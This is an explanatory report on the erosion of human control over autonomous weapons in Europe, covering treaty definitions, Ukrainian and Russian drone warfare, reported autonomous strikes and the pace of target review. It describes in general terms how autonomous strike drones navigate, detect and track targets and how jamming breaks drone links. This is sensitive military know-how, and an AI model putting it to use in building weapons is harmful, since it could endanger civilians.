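# Declining human control over autonomous weapons and the risks to European security

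## Human control over weapons and its link to European stability

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition includes old, crude weapons such as landmines. But since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, armed forces in and around Europe have increasingly used software to search for targets, tell vehicles apart, steer drones through their last seconds of flight and, in some cases, choose what to hit. NATO is planning to use such systems along its eastern border.

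Analysts disagree about whether reducing human control over weapons makes Europe safer. Supporters expect cheap, fast defences that attackers cannot overwhelm, and therefore fewer attacks. Critics expect mistakes that nobody has time to catch, in a region where a mistaken strike could draw nuclear-armed states into a conflict. Both views depend on what counts as human control of a weapon, which is hard to define.

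### One attack, step by step

Militaries divide an attack into steps, known together as a targeting cycle. The names of the steps vary, but five cover most of the cycle: find, identify, decide, attack and assess.

Suppose a brigade wants to stop enemy tanks from using a road through a wood. A surveillance drone's camera picks up a warm shape under the trees (find). An analyst or a program works out that the shape is a tank, not a tractor, and that it belongs to the enemy (identify). A commander considers whether the tank is worth a munition, whether there is a farmhouse next to it, and whether the crew is surrendering (decide). A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target, dives on the tank (attack). The surveillance drone then films the target again to show whether it is out of action and whether it was a tank at all (assess).

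Software can take over part or all of any step in an attack. The debate about human control concentrates on selecting and attacking targets, which specialists call the critical functions. A drone that finds its own way to an area raises few objections compared with one that decides on its own what to destroy there.

A person can have one of three roles in a munition's attack on a tank. With a person *in the loop*, software may mark the tank on a screen, but the munition does not attack until the operator approves. With a person *on the loop*, the munition attacks unless the operator stops it. With a person *out of the loop*, the operator sends the munition to search a wood for tanks and has no further part in the attack.

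A weapon with a human "in the loop" needs the operator's approval to strike, whereas one with a human "on the loop" can strike unless the operator vetoes it. If the operator looks away for ten seconds, only the second weapon can destroy a tank in that time. A lost radio link has the same effect, so a weapon whose manual puts a human on the loop can in practice operate with the human out of the loop, unless its designers made it break off the attack when the signal disappears.

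People still make important decisions when a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. For example, a commander may send one to attack any tank in a particular wood over the next forty minutes. That decision is made earlier than a decision to attack one particular tank, and it covers more possible targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains that the user of such a weapon cannot know in advance what it will strike, or exactly when and where. A commander therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. This is difficult because a tank crew may surrender after the commander has made that judgement.

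### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the ICRC definition, which many states share, an autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. Mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles all meet the definition. A weapon does not meet it merely by navigating autonomously or by "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen.

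That last exclusion matters a lot for drones. *Terminal guidance* is software that steers a drone to a target in the last seconds of flight, after an operator has chosen that target. With *onboard target selection*, the drone's computer picks a target that fits a category set before launch. Only onboard target selection makes a drone an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, though the two kinds of drone may look identical.

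| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | What a person can do after launch or activation | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The operator | Steer it until impact | No |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The operator | Break off, if the link and the design allow it | No |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Software, from a target profile | Watch and cancel | Yes |
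| Loitering munition with onboard target selection and no radio link | Software, from a target profile | Nothing | Yes |
| Landmine | Whatever sets off its sensor | Usually nothing | Yes |

According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines the obvious exception. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and militaries mostly use them against missiles, radars and warships where no civilians are present. The ICRC worries that armed forces are now loosening those limits.

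Governments negotiate their own description of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a report that describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the operator. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text. The description does not by itself ban any weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recounts that several delegations stressed in an earlier round of the talks that prohibitions were a separate question.

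Before the adoption, the group's chair read two understandings into the record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first is that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so a drone that can select its own targets is covered even if its main purpose is different. The second is that the people planning an attack have determined the targets if they have picked out a particular enemy formation, such as four specific tanks. If they have only named a class, such as tanks, and the system determines which ones to hit, the system still counts as autonomous.

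The wording is weakest on where "the weapon" begins and ends. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes that in a network one sensor may capture the data, a computer elsewhere may process it and a third device may strike, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination of parts is the autonomous weapon. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, had raised a similar objection to an earlier draft in *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*. It said the phrase "an integrated combination" could suggest that all the functions sit in one physical unit, which may not be the case in practice. It makes more sense to ask which functions run without a person than to classify whole machines as autonomous or not.

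Autonomy also comes in degrees within a single function. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues write of "levels and shades" of autonomy and treat predictability as a spectrum on which no real weapon is fully predictable or fully unpredictable. They also count range, time in the air and payload among the sources of danger. Two munitions could run the same selection software, but one might be confined to the wood for twenty minutes while the other could roam for hours far from its crew. The second munition's operators would have less time to react and would know less about its surroundings.

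### Meaningful human control

An operator in the loop has very little control over a weapon if they have only three seconds, a blurred image and no idea why the software highlighted a particular object, even if they have a button to press. This problem gave rise to the phrase *meaningful human control*, which means control by people who understand the weapon and its surroundings and have the time and means to change the outcome.

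States do not agree on its exact content. In UN drafts the usual phrase became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the choice between the two names as less important than what stands behind them. The fullest account of what might stand behind them is in a draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under that draft, states should:

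- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a system can carry out on its own;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.

A later draft also required these systems to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep those requirements and called predictable and reliable targeting functions essential to meaningful human control. States removed all four words before adopting the final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among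 the governments that insisted on weakening the text. The final version still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

Governments then gave differing explanations of what they had agreed to. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate told the group that the text should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, while Austria's said that humans must always remain in control and warned against a "myriad of national approaches", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A government can sincerely endorse human control and still launch a munition that nobody is monitoring.

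### Deterrence, crises and escalation

A few ideas from strategic studies help explain how weapons affect European stability. *Deterrence* means persuading an opponent not to attack by making an attack look likely to fail or to bring the attacker more harm than gain. *Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A weapon that deters well in peacetime may damage crisis stability if it works best when used first, or if its owner fears losing it to an early strike.

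*Escalation* means that a conflict widens or grows more intense, and it can happen in three ways:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a government chooses it, for example by striking deeper into enemy territory to force a surrender.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a deliberate act crosses a line its author did not know the other side had drawn. A border force might shoot down a surveillance drone without knowing that the other side relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack.
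- **Accidental escalation:** the conflict widens because of an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction that sends a loitering munition into a patrol on the wrong side of a border.

Most of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns the inadvertent and accidental kinds. Four organisations have some part in managing these risks in Europe:

- NATO is a military alliance of 32 North American and European countries that treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.
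- The European Union (EU) imposes sanctions, runs missions abroad and pays for joint defence research and purchasing, but its member states keep command of their own forces.
- The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) is a forum for arms control and confidence-building that works by consensus and includes Russia, Ukraine and the United States.
- The Council of Europe protects human rights, chiefly through the European Court of Human Rights, and its statute leaves national defence outside its scope.

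### Nadibaidze's two claims

The argument linking declining human control over weapons to European security in particular comes from *Commitment to Control over Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (Nadibaidze, 2021), an essay that shared first prize in an OSCE competition. Nadibaidze was then a doctoral student at the University of Southern Denmark. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy published a revised version in January 2022 as *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*. Nadibaidze thought the public debate was wrongly focused on future "killer robots", when air defences, ground vehicles and loitering munitions with some autonomy were already in service.

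Her first claim is that practice is reducing human control without anyone deciding to reduce it. No international rules cover these weapons specifically, so armed forces automate one function after another. Each step changes what operators do, and with repetition the change comes to seem normal and then acceptable. She compares this to the way the spread of armed drones encouraged targeted killing. Her main evidence is a study of air defence systems, which found that automation had reduced operators' ability to control particular targeting decisions. She also points to the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, where both sides flew drones and outsiders could not verify how much control people kept over them.

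The second claim is that differing definitions of autonomy may make states less secure. Nadibaidze found that France, Russia and the United Kingdom all promised to keep weapons under human control but defined autonomy differently. One state may therefore build what it regards as an ordinary weapon but its neighbour regards as a lethal autonomous system. The neighbour automates in response, the first state automates further, and both end up less secure than before. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*. Nadibaidze did not think the outcome was inevitable, and proposed an OSCE declaration on human control as a first step.

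She published this a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so her battlefield cases are Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya. In Libya, a UN panel reported a possible autonomous attack, which she considered hard to confirm. She also complained that states had no common description of autonomous weapons, but they now have one. However, the CCW's November 2026 conference stopped short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition.

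The essay is short, and several links in its argument need more evidence than it gives:

1. **Control over the critical functions is really falling.** Automated flying and searching would not be enough. If nobody can verify how much control people kept in Nagorno-Karabakh, nobody can show that it fell there either.
2. **Nobody decided on it.** This seems plausible for air defence crews who slowly came to rely on their consoles. It fits less well where a defence ministry openly orders drones that select their own targets.
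3. **Less control leads to more mistakes, or worse ones.** Nadibaidze cites the point that the risk of failure can never be entirely eliminated, but that is true of every weapon, including one in the hands of a frightened nineteen-year-old. The useful comparison is between error rates with and without a person. Russia's delegate in Geneva asserted that autonomy can reduce harm. Blanchard and colleagues, on the other hand, note that one malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks, which is a kind of error that a single tired soldier is less likely to produce.
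4. **A mistaken strike would widen a conflict.** Governments stand between the strike and the war, and they can investigate, apologise or choose to ignore it.
5. **Different words cause misjudgement.** The essay offers no case in which a state misread a rival's weapon because of a definition. General staffs presumably rely more on intelligence about what a weapon can do than on statements in Geneva. Still, autonomy is mostly software, and a satellite photograph cannot show it, so declarations may count for more here than they do with tanks.
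6. **The result is an arms race that leaves everyone less secure.** The same weapons might instead convince an attacker that an invasion would fail. A security dilemma is worst when neighbours cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, so much depends on whether Russia could distinguish a belt of short-range drones guarding a border from a force getting ready to cross it.

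## Jamming and the move of target selection onto the drone

Nadibaidze expected human control to decline through habit. In Ukraine, jamming is a more direct cause. Most strike drones need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies work hard to cut it. This matters because the war is fought largely with drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has estimated that they account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

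### How jamming breaks an attack

The most common strike drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter carrying explosives. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera, often through goggles, and flies the drone into the target. This requires one radio signal to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and another to carry the video back.

A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with distance, and armies put jammers on or beside the things they want to protect, so the pilot's signal gets weaker relative to the jamming as the drone approaches its target. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and trees make this worse, because they often block the line of sight between the pilot and a drone diving towards a vehicle.

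*Electronic warfare* means jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation and sensors. Deception is mainly a problem for drones that fly long distances by satellite navigation, because a false signal can send them well off course. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a 2026 study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues for the French Institute of International Relations, describes a shift towards such deception after Russia modernised its satellite navigation equipment.

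Pilots can switch between frequencies, but jammers can follow them. Some Ukrainian units control their drones by satellite instead. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) visited a regiment that hunts Russian supply traffic with the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone. It connects to satellite internet, so its operator can sit in a control room anywhere in Ukraine and keep control until impact. But the drone depends on a satellite network that somebody else owns. Kostiuk and colleagues list reliance on a single provider, and the provider's ability to switch off coverage by area, among the risks Ukraine has faced.

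### Three ways around the jammer

The simplest way to protect a drone from jamming is to control it through a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies, and the fibre carries the commands and video, so radio jammers can't block them. Kostiuk and colleagues date the arrival of these drones to 2024. The operator still makes every decision up to the moment of impact, usually with a better picture than radio provides. The drawbacks are mostly physical. The spool adds weight that could have gone into explosives or batteries, its length limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. Each drone also still needs its own pilot.

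With terminal guidance, software takes over near the end of the flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drones dozens of military units already use. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick and selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. In this model, the onboard computer controls the last 500 metres.

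The operator still chooses the target, but the last human decision now comes at lock-on. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, found that software could recognise targets at an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in the best conditions, up from 300 metres earlier. At the same speed, a drone that locks on from two kilometres away takes 72 seconds to reach its target. In that time a crew could climb out of their vehicle and surrender, but the pilot could not call off the attack if jamming had cut the link.

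Lock-on also preserves some of the pilot's control. If a drone loses its radio signal 200 metres from a tank, lock-on keeps it heading towards the object the pilot picked, whereas a drone that depends on the signal may come down anywhere.

The military benefit looks large. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. Units using it often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and soldiers can learn the autonomous features in half an hour to a day. These numbers are rough. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and it notes that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a precise point. Still, even half that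 effect would make commanders want the software.

Onboard target selection also takes the choice of target away from the pilot. The operator sets a route, an area and a category of target, then launches the drone. The launch is the last human decision, and for a long-range drone it can come hours before the strike. The drone needs no radio link, so jamming the radio has no effect.

A fibre-optic drone is as hard to jam as one that selects its own targets, and it leaves a person in control, so jamming only partly explains why an army would move target selection onto the drone. Manpower and distance are the other reasons. A Ukrainian developer with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that one operator could strike several targets at once, which appeals to an army short of soldiers. Crews could also launch from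 further back, out of reach of the Russian units that hunt them.

Russia has an additional reason to move target selection onto the drone, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Hitting a moving target far behind the front requires either a live link, through a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, or a drone that can find the target itself. An army with neither can attack only places whose coordinates it already knows. If this is right, the side with poorer communications has the stronger incentive to give up human control.

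Moving target selection onto the drone requires a better computer and adds weight and power consumption. It also removes a pilot who might have noticed that the software had picked the wrong target.

### Inside an autonomous strike drone

An autonomous strike drone has a camera, a small computer, stored terrain images and an object detector, which is a program trained to recognise certain kinds of object. The computer sends commands to the flight controller, the circuit that runs the motors.

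On the way to the target area, the drone's camera films the ground and its computer compares the picture with stored images that have known coordinates. A match gives the drone's position without a satellite signal. American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s, but the equipment has since shrunk. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN describe the unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile as weighing about 20 kilograms and running on an Intel i386 processor. A Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card, can now do the same job. Russia fits a module of this kind, named Susanin, to its Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones.

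The object detector takes over near the target. Engineers train it on many examples, such as hours of combat footage in which people have marked the tanks and trucks. In each frame of video, it draws boxes around the objects it recognises and gives each box a category and a score. If the score for "tank" passes a threshold set by the designers, the computer treats the object as a target. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, showed Euromaidan Press pictures of Russian vehicles with their scores, which reached 90% for some vehicles close to the camera and were lower for those further away. The score measures only how closely an object resembles the training examples, so it doesn't indicate whether the crew is surrendering or who is standing next to the vehicle.

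The last program tracks the chosen box from frame to frame and uses its position to steer the drone until impact. If the box drifts to the left of the picture, the drone turns left until the box is back in the middle.

Terminal guidance strictly needs only this last program, because the pilot supplies the first box. With onboard selection, the detector supplies that box, and everything after that can be the same. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the same kind of image-recognition software can navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. He also said that his company's drones are nothing like a Terminator, and its head of testing said that humans select the drones' targets.

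Sources disagree about how big a step it is from one to the other. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN think it is a single step that no longer depends on hardware or software, since the existing parts can already run the whole attack. Developers who talked to Euromaidan Press were much less confident. Walrus expected the hardest part to be combining everything into one working control system. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes terrain-matching drones for Ukraine, called the matching "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". Good thermal cameras are expensive, and detection becomes unreliable when a target fills only a few pixels.

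These views conflict less than they seem to. A drone that attacks the first thing resembling a fuel tank is fairly easy to build, but making it reliably attack only the right targets is hard. An army that can tolerate mistakes will therefore field drones that choose their own targets sooner. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that even a 25% error rate would not matter to an attacker with enough cheap drones. Those errors would still endanger anyone near the places hit by mistake.

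### Four cases and their evidence

The first widely discussed case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had pursued retreating fighters there in 2020. The panel did not establish whether software had picked the targets or whether anyone had died, and experts still dispute what happened.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* about a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. By his account, ten quadcopters flew a preset route to a section of the front, then switched to a "Terminator mode", searching for targets and attacking whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying there was no connection to the drones and no video. People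 then flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

There is no further evidence of the test. Hsu (2026), in *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers*, notes that apparently nothing showed what the drones had attacked. Observers inferred the cause of death from the bodies, in a place where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. Kokhanovskyy's current company took no part in the test, and Kyiv has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. Proof is lacking partly because a drone designed to send nothing back leaves no video or operator's log.

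The test would also have gone against Ukrainian policy, although the policy is unclear. Company representatives at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said the government bans AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this would forbid the terminal guidance Ukrainian units use every day, so they presumably meant that software may not choose the target. CSIS had found that Ukrainian law and policy did not formally define an autonomous weapon. According to Tom's Hardware, officials were already talking to companies about loosening the rule.

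The evidence is much better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a small winged Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. *The New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise its findings.

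Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had hit the city. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, picked what to hit. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching a tank. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report, says it crashed into a wall.

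Their case rests on four findings, and they are not equally strong:

- **No antenna.** The drones carried cameras but had no antenna for talking to an operator. This rules out a pilot in the ordinary sense. It does not show that software chose a target, because a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either.
- **No radio signals.** The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. The same reservation applies.
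- **An Nvidia Jetson Orin.** This small computer, made for robots and machine vision, costs a few hundred dollars. It can run an object detector, but it can also just match terrain. Since a cheaper board is enough for terrain matching, its presence suggests something more ambitious without proving it.
- **Readable code.** Nobody had encrypted the module. The experts found terrain images on it, and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

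The code distinguishes onboard target selection from advanced navigation, and both summaries rely solely on the Ukrainian side's reading of it. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they showed a Jetson Orin, and said that it does not sell the product in Russia but cannot trace every unit that resellers pass on. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. However, Ukrainian investigators had found the same combination of camera, computer and missing antenna before 6 July, and its presence in several wrecks makes it harder to dismiss as a one-off. They also said that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

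Under the ICRC's definition, this was an autonomous weapon, because the drone was built to strike when its camera detected something matching a stored profile. Under the reading that the chair of the Geneva talks put on record, a defender of the attack could argue that it was not, because people had already determined the target by naming one petrol station. But they had not determined which object there the drone would strike, which may also make it harder to establish who is liable for the deaths.

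Kateryna Bondar, the researcher who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also limits the claim to deaths that Russia inflicted, so the earlier Ukrainian test does not contradict it.

**Ukrainian tests in Crimea.** Fedorov told *The New York Times* at the end of July that Ukraine's armed forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks as of late August. Outsiders have no wreckage or code to examine, but Fedorov had little reason to invent the tests, because he had run the defence ministry and was describing his own side, which officially does not field such weapons. His statement shows that tests took place, but not how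 many drones took part, what they hit or how often they chose the wrong target.

### How common full autonomy is

CSIS, using evidence up to the end of 2024, found that AI on the Ukrainian battlefield helped only with particular functions, such as recognition, tracking and navigation, while people still decided whether to attack. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Even the first attack carried out entirely by uncrewed machines, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, relied on people steering the machines remotely.

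CSIS counted a system as autonomous only if it could accomplish goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A drone that looks for propane tanks at one petrol station would not meet that standard, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. So the claim that "autonomy is not yet present" can be true even if a drone has chosen its own target.

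Terminal guidance has become much more common since then. In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues wrote that AI was mainly used at the front for guidance in the final approach, route correction and target tracking, and that people still made the lethal decisions. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press much the same that spring, and one of them called it "task-level autonomy". By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using a single company's model, according to NPR. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which it uses against incoming attack drones, work similarly. Some fly to the interception point and lock on by themselves, but an operator selects the target, orders the strike and can cancel it.

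Onboard target selection is at a much earlier stage. According to Meduza's summary of the Zaporizhzhia investigation, machine vision was in large-scale use only for locking on to a target that an operator had already chosen, and both countries were experimenting with its other uses. In September, McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them were plausible within a few years. None of these accounts gives the number of drones that select their own targets today.

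There are some signs of larger plans. Ukrainian military intelligence said in August that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, and some of Russia's Geran-2 attack drones also carry one. *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026) relays a report in *The Atlantic* about a planned Ukrainian campaign using drones that could identify targets despite jamming. The *Atlantic* report relied on two anonymous sources, who said that preparations stopped in July, and a Ukrainian presidential official denied that the project had existed.

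Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. She also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over the city in daylight within 48 hours and believes that Russia is using such raids to calibrate its software. However, Luzghin is describing optical terminal guidance rather than target selection, and he infers Russia's purpose from the timing. Kryzhanivska also reports that one Molniya model is going into mass production, but even if thousands are built, they may not all carry target-selecting software.

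CSIS's finding therefore still holds for the typical drone in this war, which a person steers or aims, but no longer for every drone. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, Russia has repeatedly used onboard target selection against a city since May 2026. Fedorov says Ukraine has also tested it in combat. Both uses seem deliberate, unlike the unplanned drift that Nadibaidze described, because engineers had to train a detector on chosen categories of target and commanders had to launch the drones knowing that nobody could call them back.

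Wider use could come quickly, because drones with terminal guidance already carry a camera and a computer. Walrus expected adoption to grow within 18 months. NPR reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has similarly warned that AI might be taking the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Outsiders may find the change hard to detect, because the two kinds of drone can leave nearly identical wreckage. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell them apart only because the module was unencrypted. Ukrainian developers already encrypt theirs so that Russia cannot copy them.

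## Target volume, speed and the weakening of human approval

In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a person still picks the target. But that person's control can shrink even if the rules stay the same, because software can propose targets faster than anyone can check them.

### From alert to attack

Ukrainian troops share battlefield information through Delta, an online map they can open on a phone, tablet or computer. One part of Delta, Vezha, carries live drone video. Avengers, an AI platform from the defence ministry, searches that video for enemy vehicles and equipment.

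Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with a group supporting Ukraine, describes how an alert leads to an attack. An operator has thirty live feeds on screen when an alert flashes beside one of them. The operator looks at the object, classifies it as specifically as the picture allows (perhaps "howitzer" or just "unknown") and publishes it to the map with coordinates, the time, an image and the operator's user name. If the local commander has already delegated the authority, another crew can attack it immediately.

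Avengers cannot fire weapons. A person has to confirm the object, and someone has to decide to attack it. The second check depends on the first because the strike crew starts from the label the first person attached. The crew can open the image or message whoever reported the object, but that takes time, and much of the article's case for Delta is that it saves time.

### Fifty seconds per item

Avengers automatically detects 12,000 enemy vehicles and pieces of equipment a week, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The figure dates from September 2024, when RBC-Ukraine reported it in *Ukrainian Armed Forces identify 12 000 targets*. If one reviewer were on duty at all times, which would take a rota of four or five people, they would have about 50 seconds per item.

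Adding reviewers would give each of them more time, but second looks would use up some of it. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a second look takes as long as the first.

| Reviewers on duty at any moment | No second looks | A quarter of items get a second look | Half of items get a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 40 s | 34 s |
| 3 | 2 min 31 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 41 s |
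| 10 | 8 min 24 s | 6 min 43 s | 5 min 36 s |

In fifty seconds, a reviewer can probably tell a tank from a haystack in a clear picture, but can't ask the drone crew whether anyone is living in the farmhouse next to it. A single reviewer who spent 20 seconds on every item and another five minutes on one in ten, averaging 50 seconds per item, would only just keep up. If one item in four needed the extra five minutes, nearly two reviewers would be required.

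Detections also bunch together, because armies move vehicles in columns and attack in waves. If half of the week's items came in the busiest tenth of the week, one reviewer would have ten seconds for each of them.

None of this measures what Ukrainian reviewers do. Many units share the work, and the ministry's announcement does not give the number of reviewers or explain whether a tank filmed by three drones counts once or three times. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* gives a much lower figure, "thousands of potential targets each month". At 5,000 a month, one reviewer would have more than eight minutes per item.

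On the other hand, the war has sped up since 2024. In *DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day* (2026), the ministry reports that confirmed drone strikes almost doubled from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. The June figure works out to more than 6,600 strikes a day, nearly four times the daily detections the ministry reported for Avengers in 2024. So unless Avengers' detections have grown just as fast, most strikes presumably still begin with a person spotting a target.

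The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* warns that at such volumes, exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly evaluate, and says this has already happened in Gaza. Csernatoni's *The Fog of AI War* (2026) cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men as possible targets. Analysts reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation, largely to confirm that the target was male.

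The comparison with Avengers is limited because a reviewer can identify a tank in a picture but cannot tell from one whether a man belongs to an armed group. Lavender's reviewers would have needed different evidence as well as more time.

Other European armed forces are getting closer to this way of working. Britain has signed a deal for access to the Avengers database, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Delta has exchanged data with Poland's artillery system. NATO's planned sensor network along its eastern border would produce many more alerts.

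### The longer record of air defence

Air defence crews have worked with fast, partly automatic weapons for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several disasters in detail. Nadibaidze's claim that practice is eroding control is based on this study.

Bode and Watts argue that human control becomes meaningless in two ways. The operator may have no time to think during an attack. Several short-range systems, including the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. Over the years, upgrades also gradually move work to the computer, until the operator's job is small but impossibly difficult. The operator must monitor a computer that is nearly always right and recognise within seconds when it is wrong.

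Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for the US Army, said that in practice a "warm body" at the console could be enough.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air defence system.

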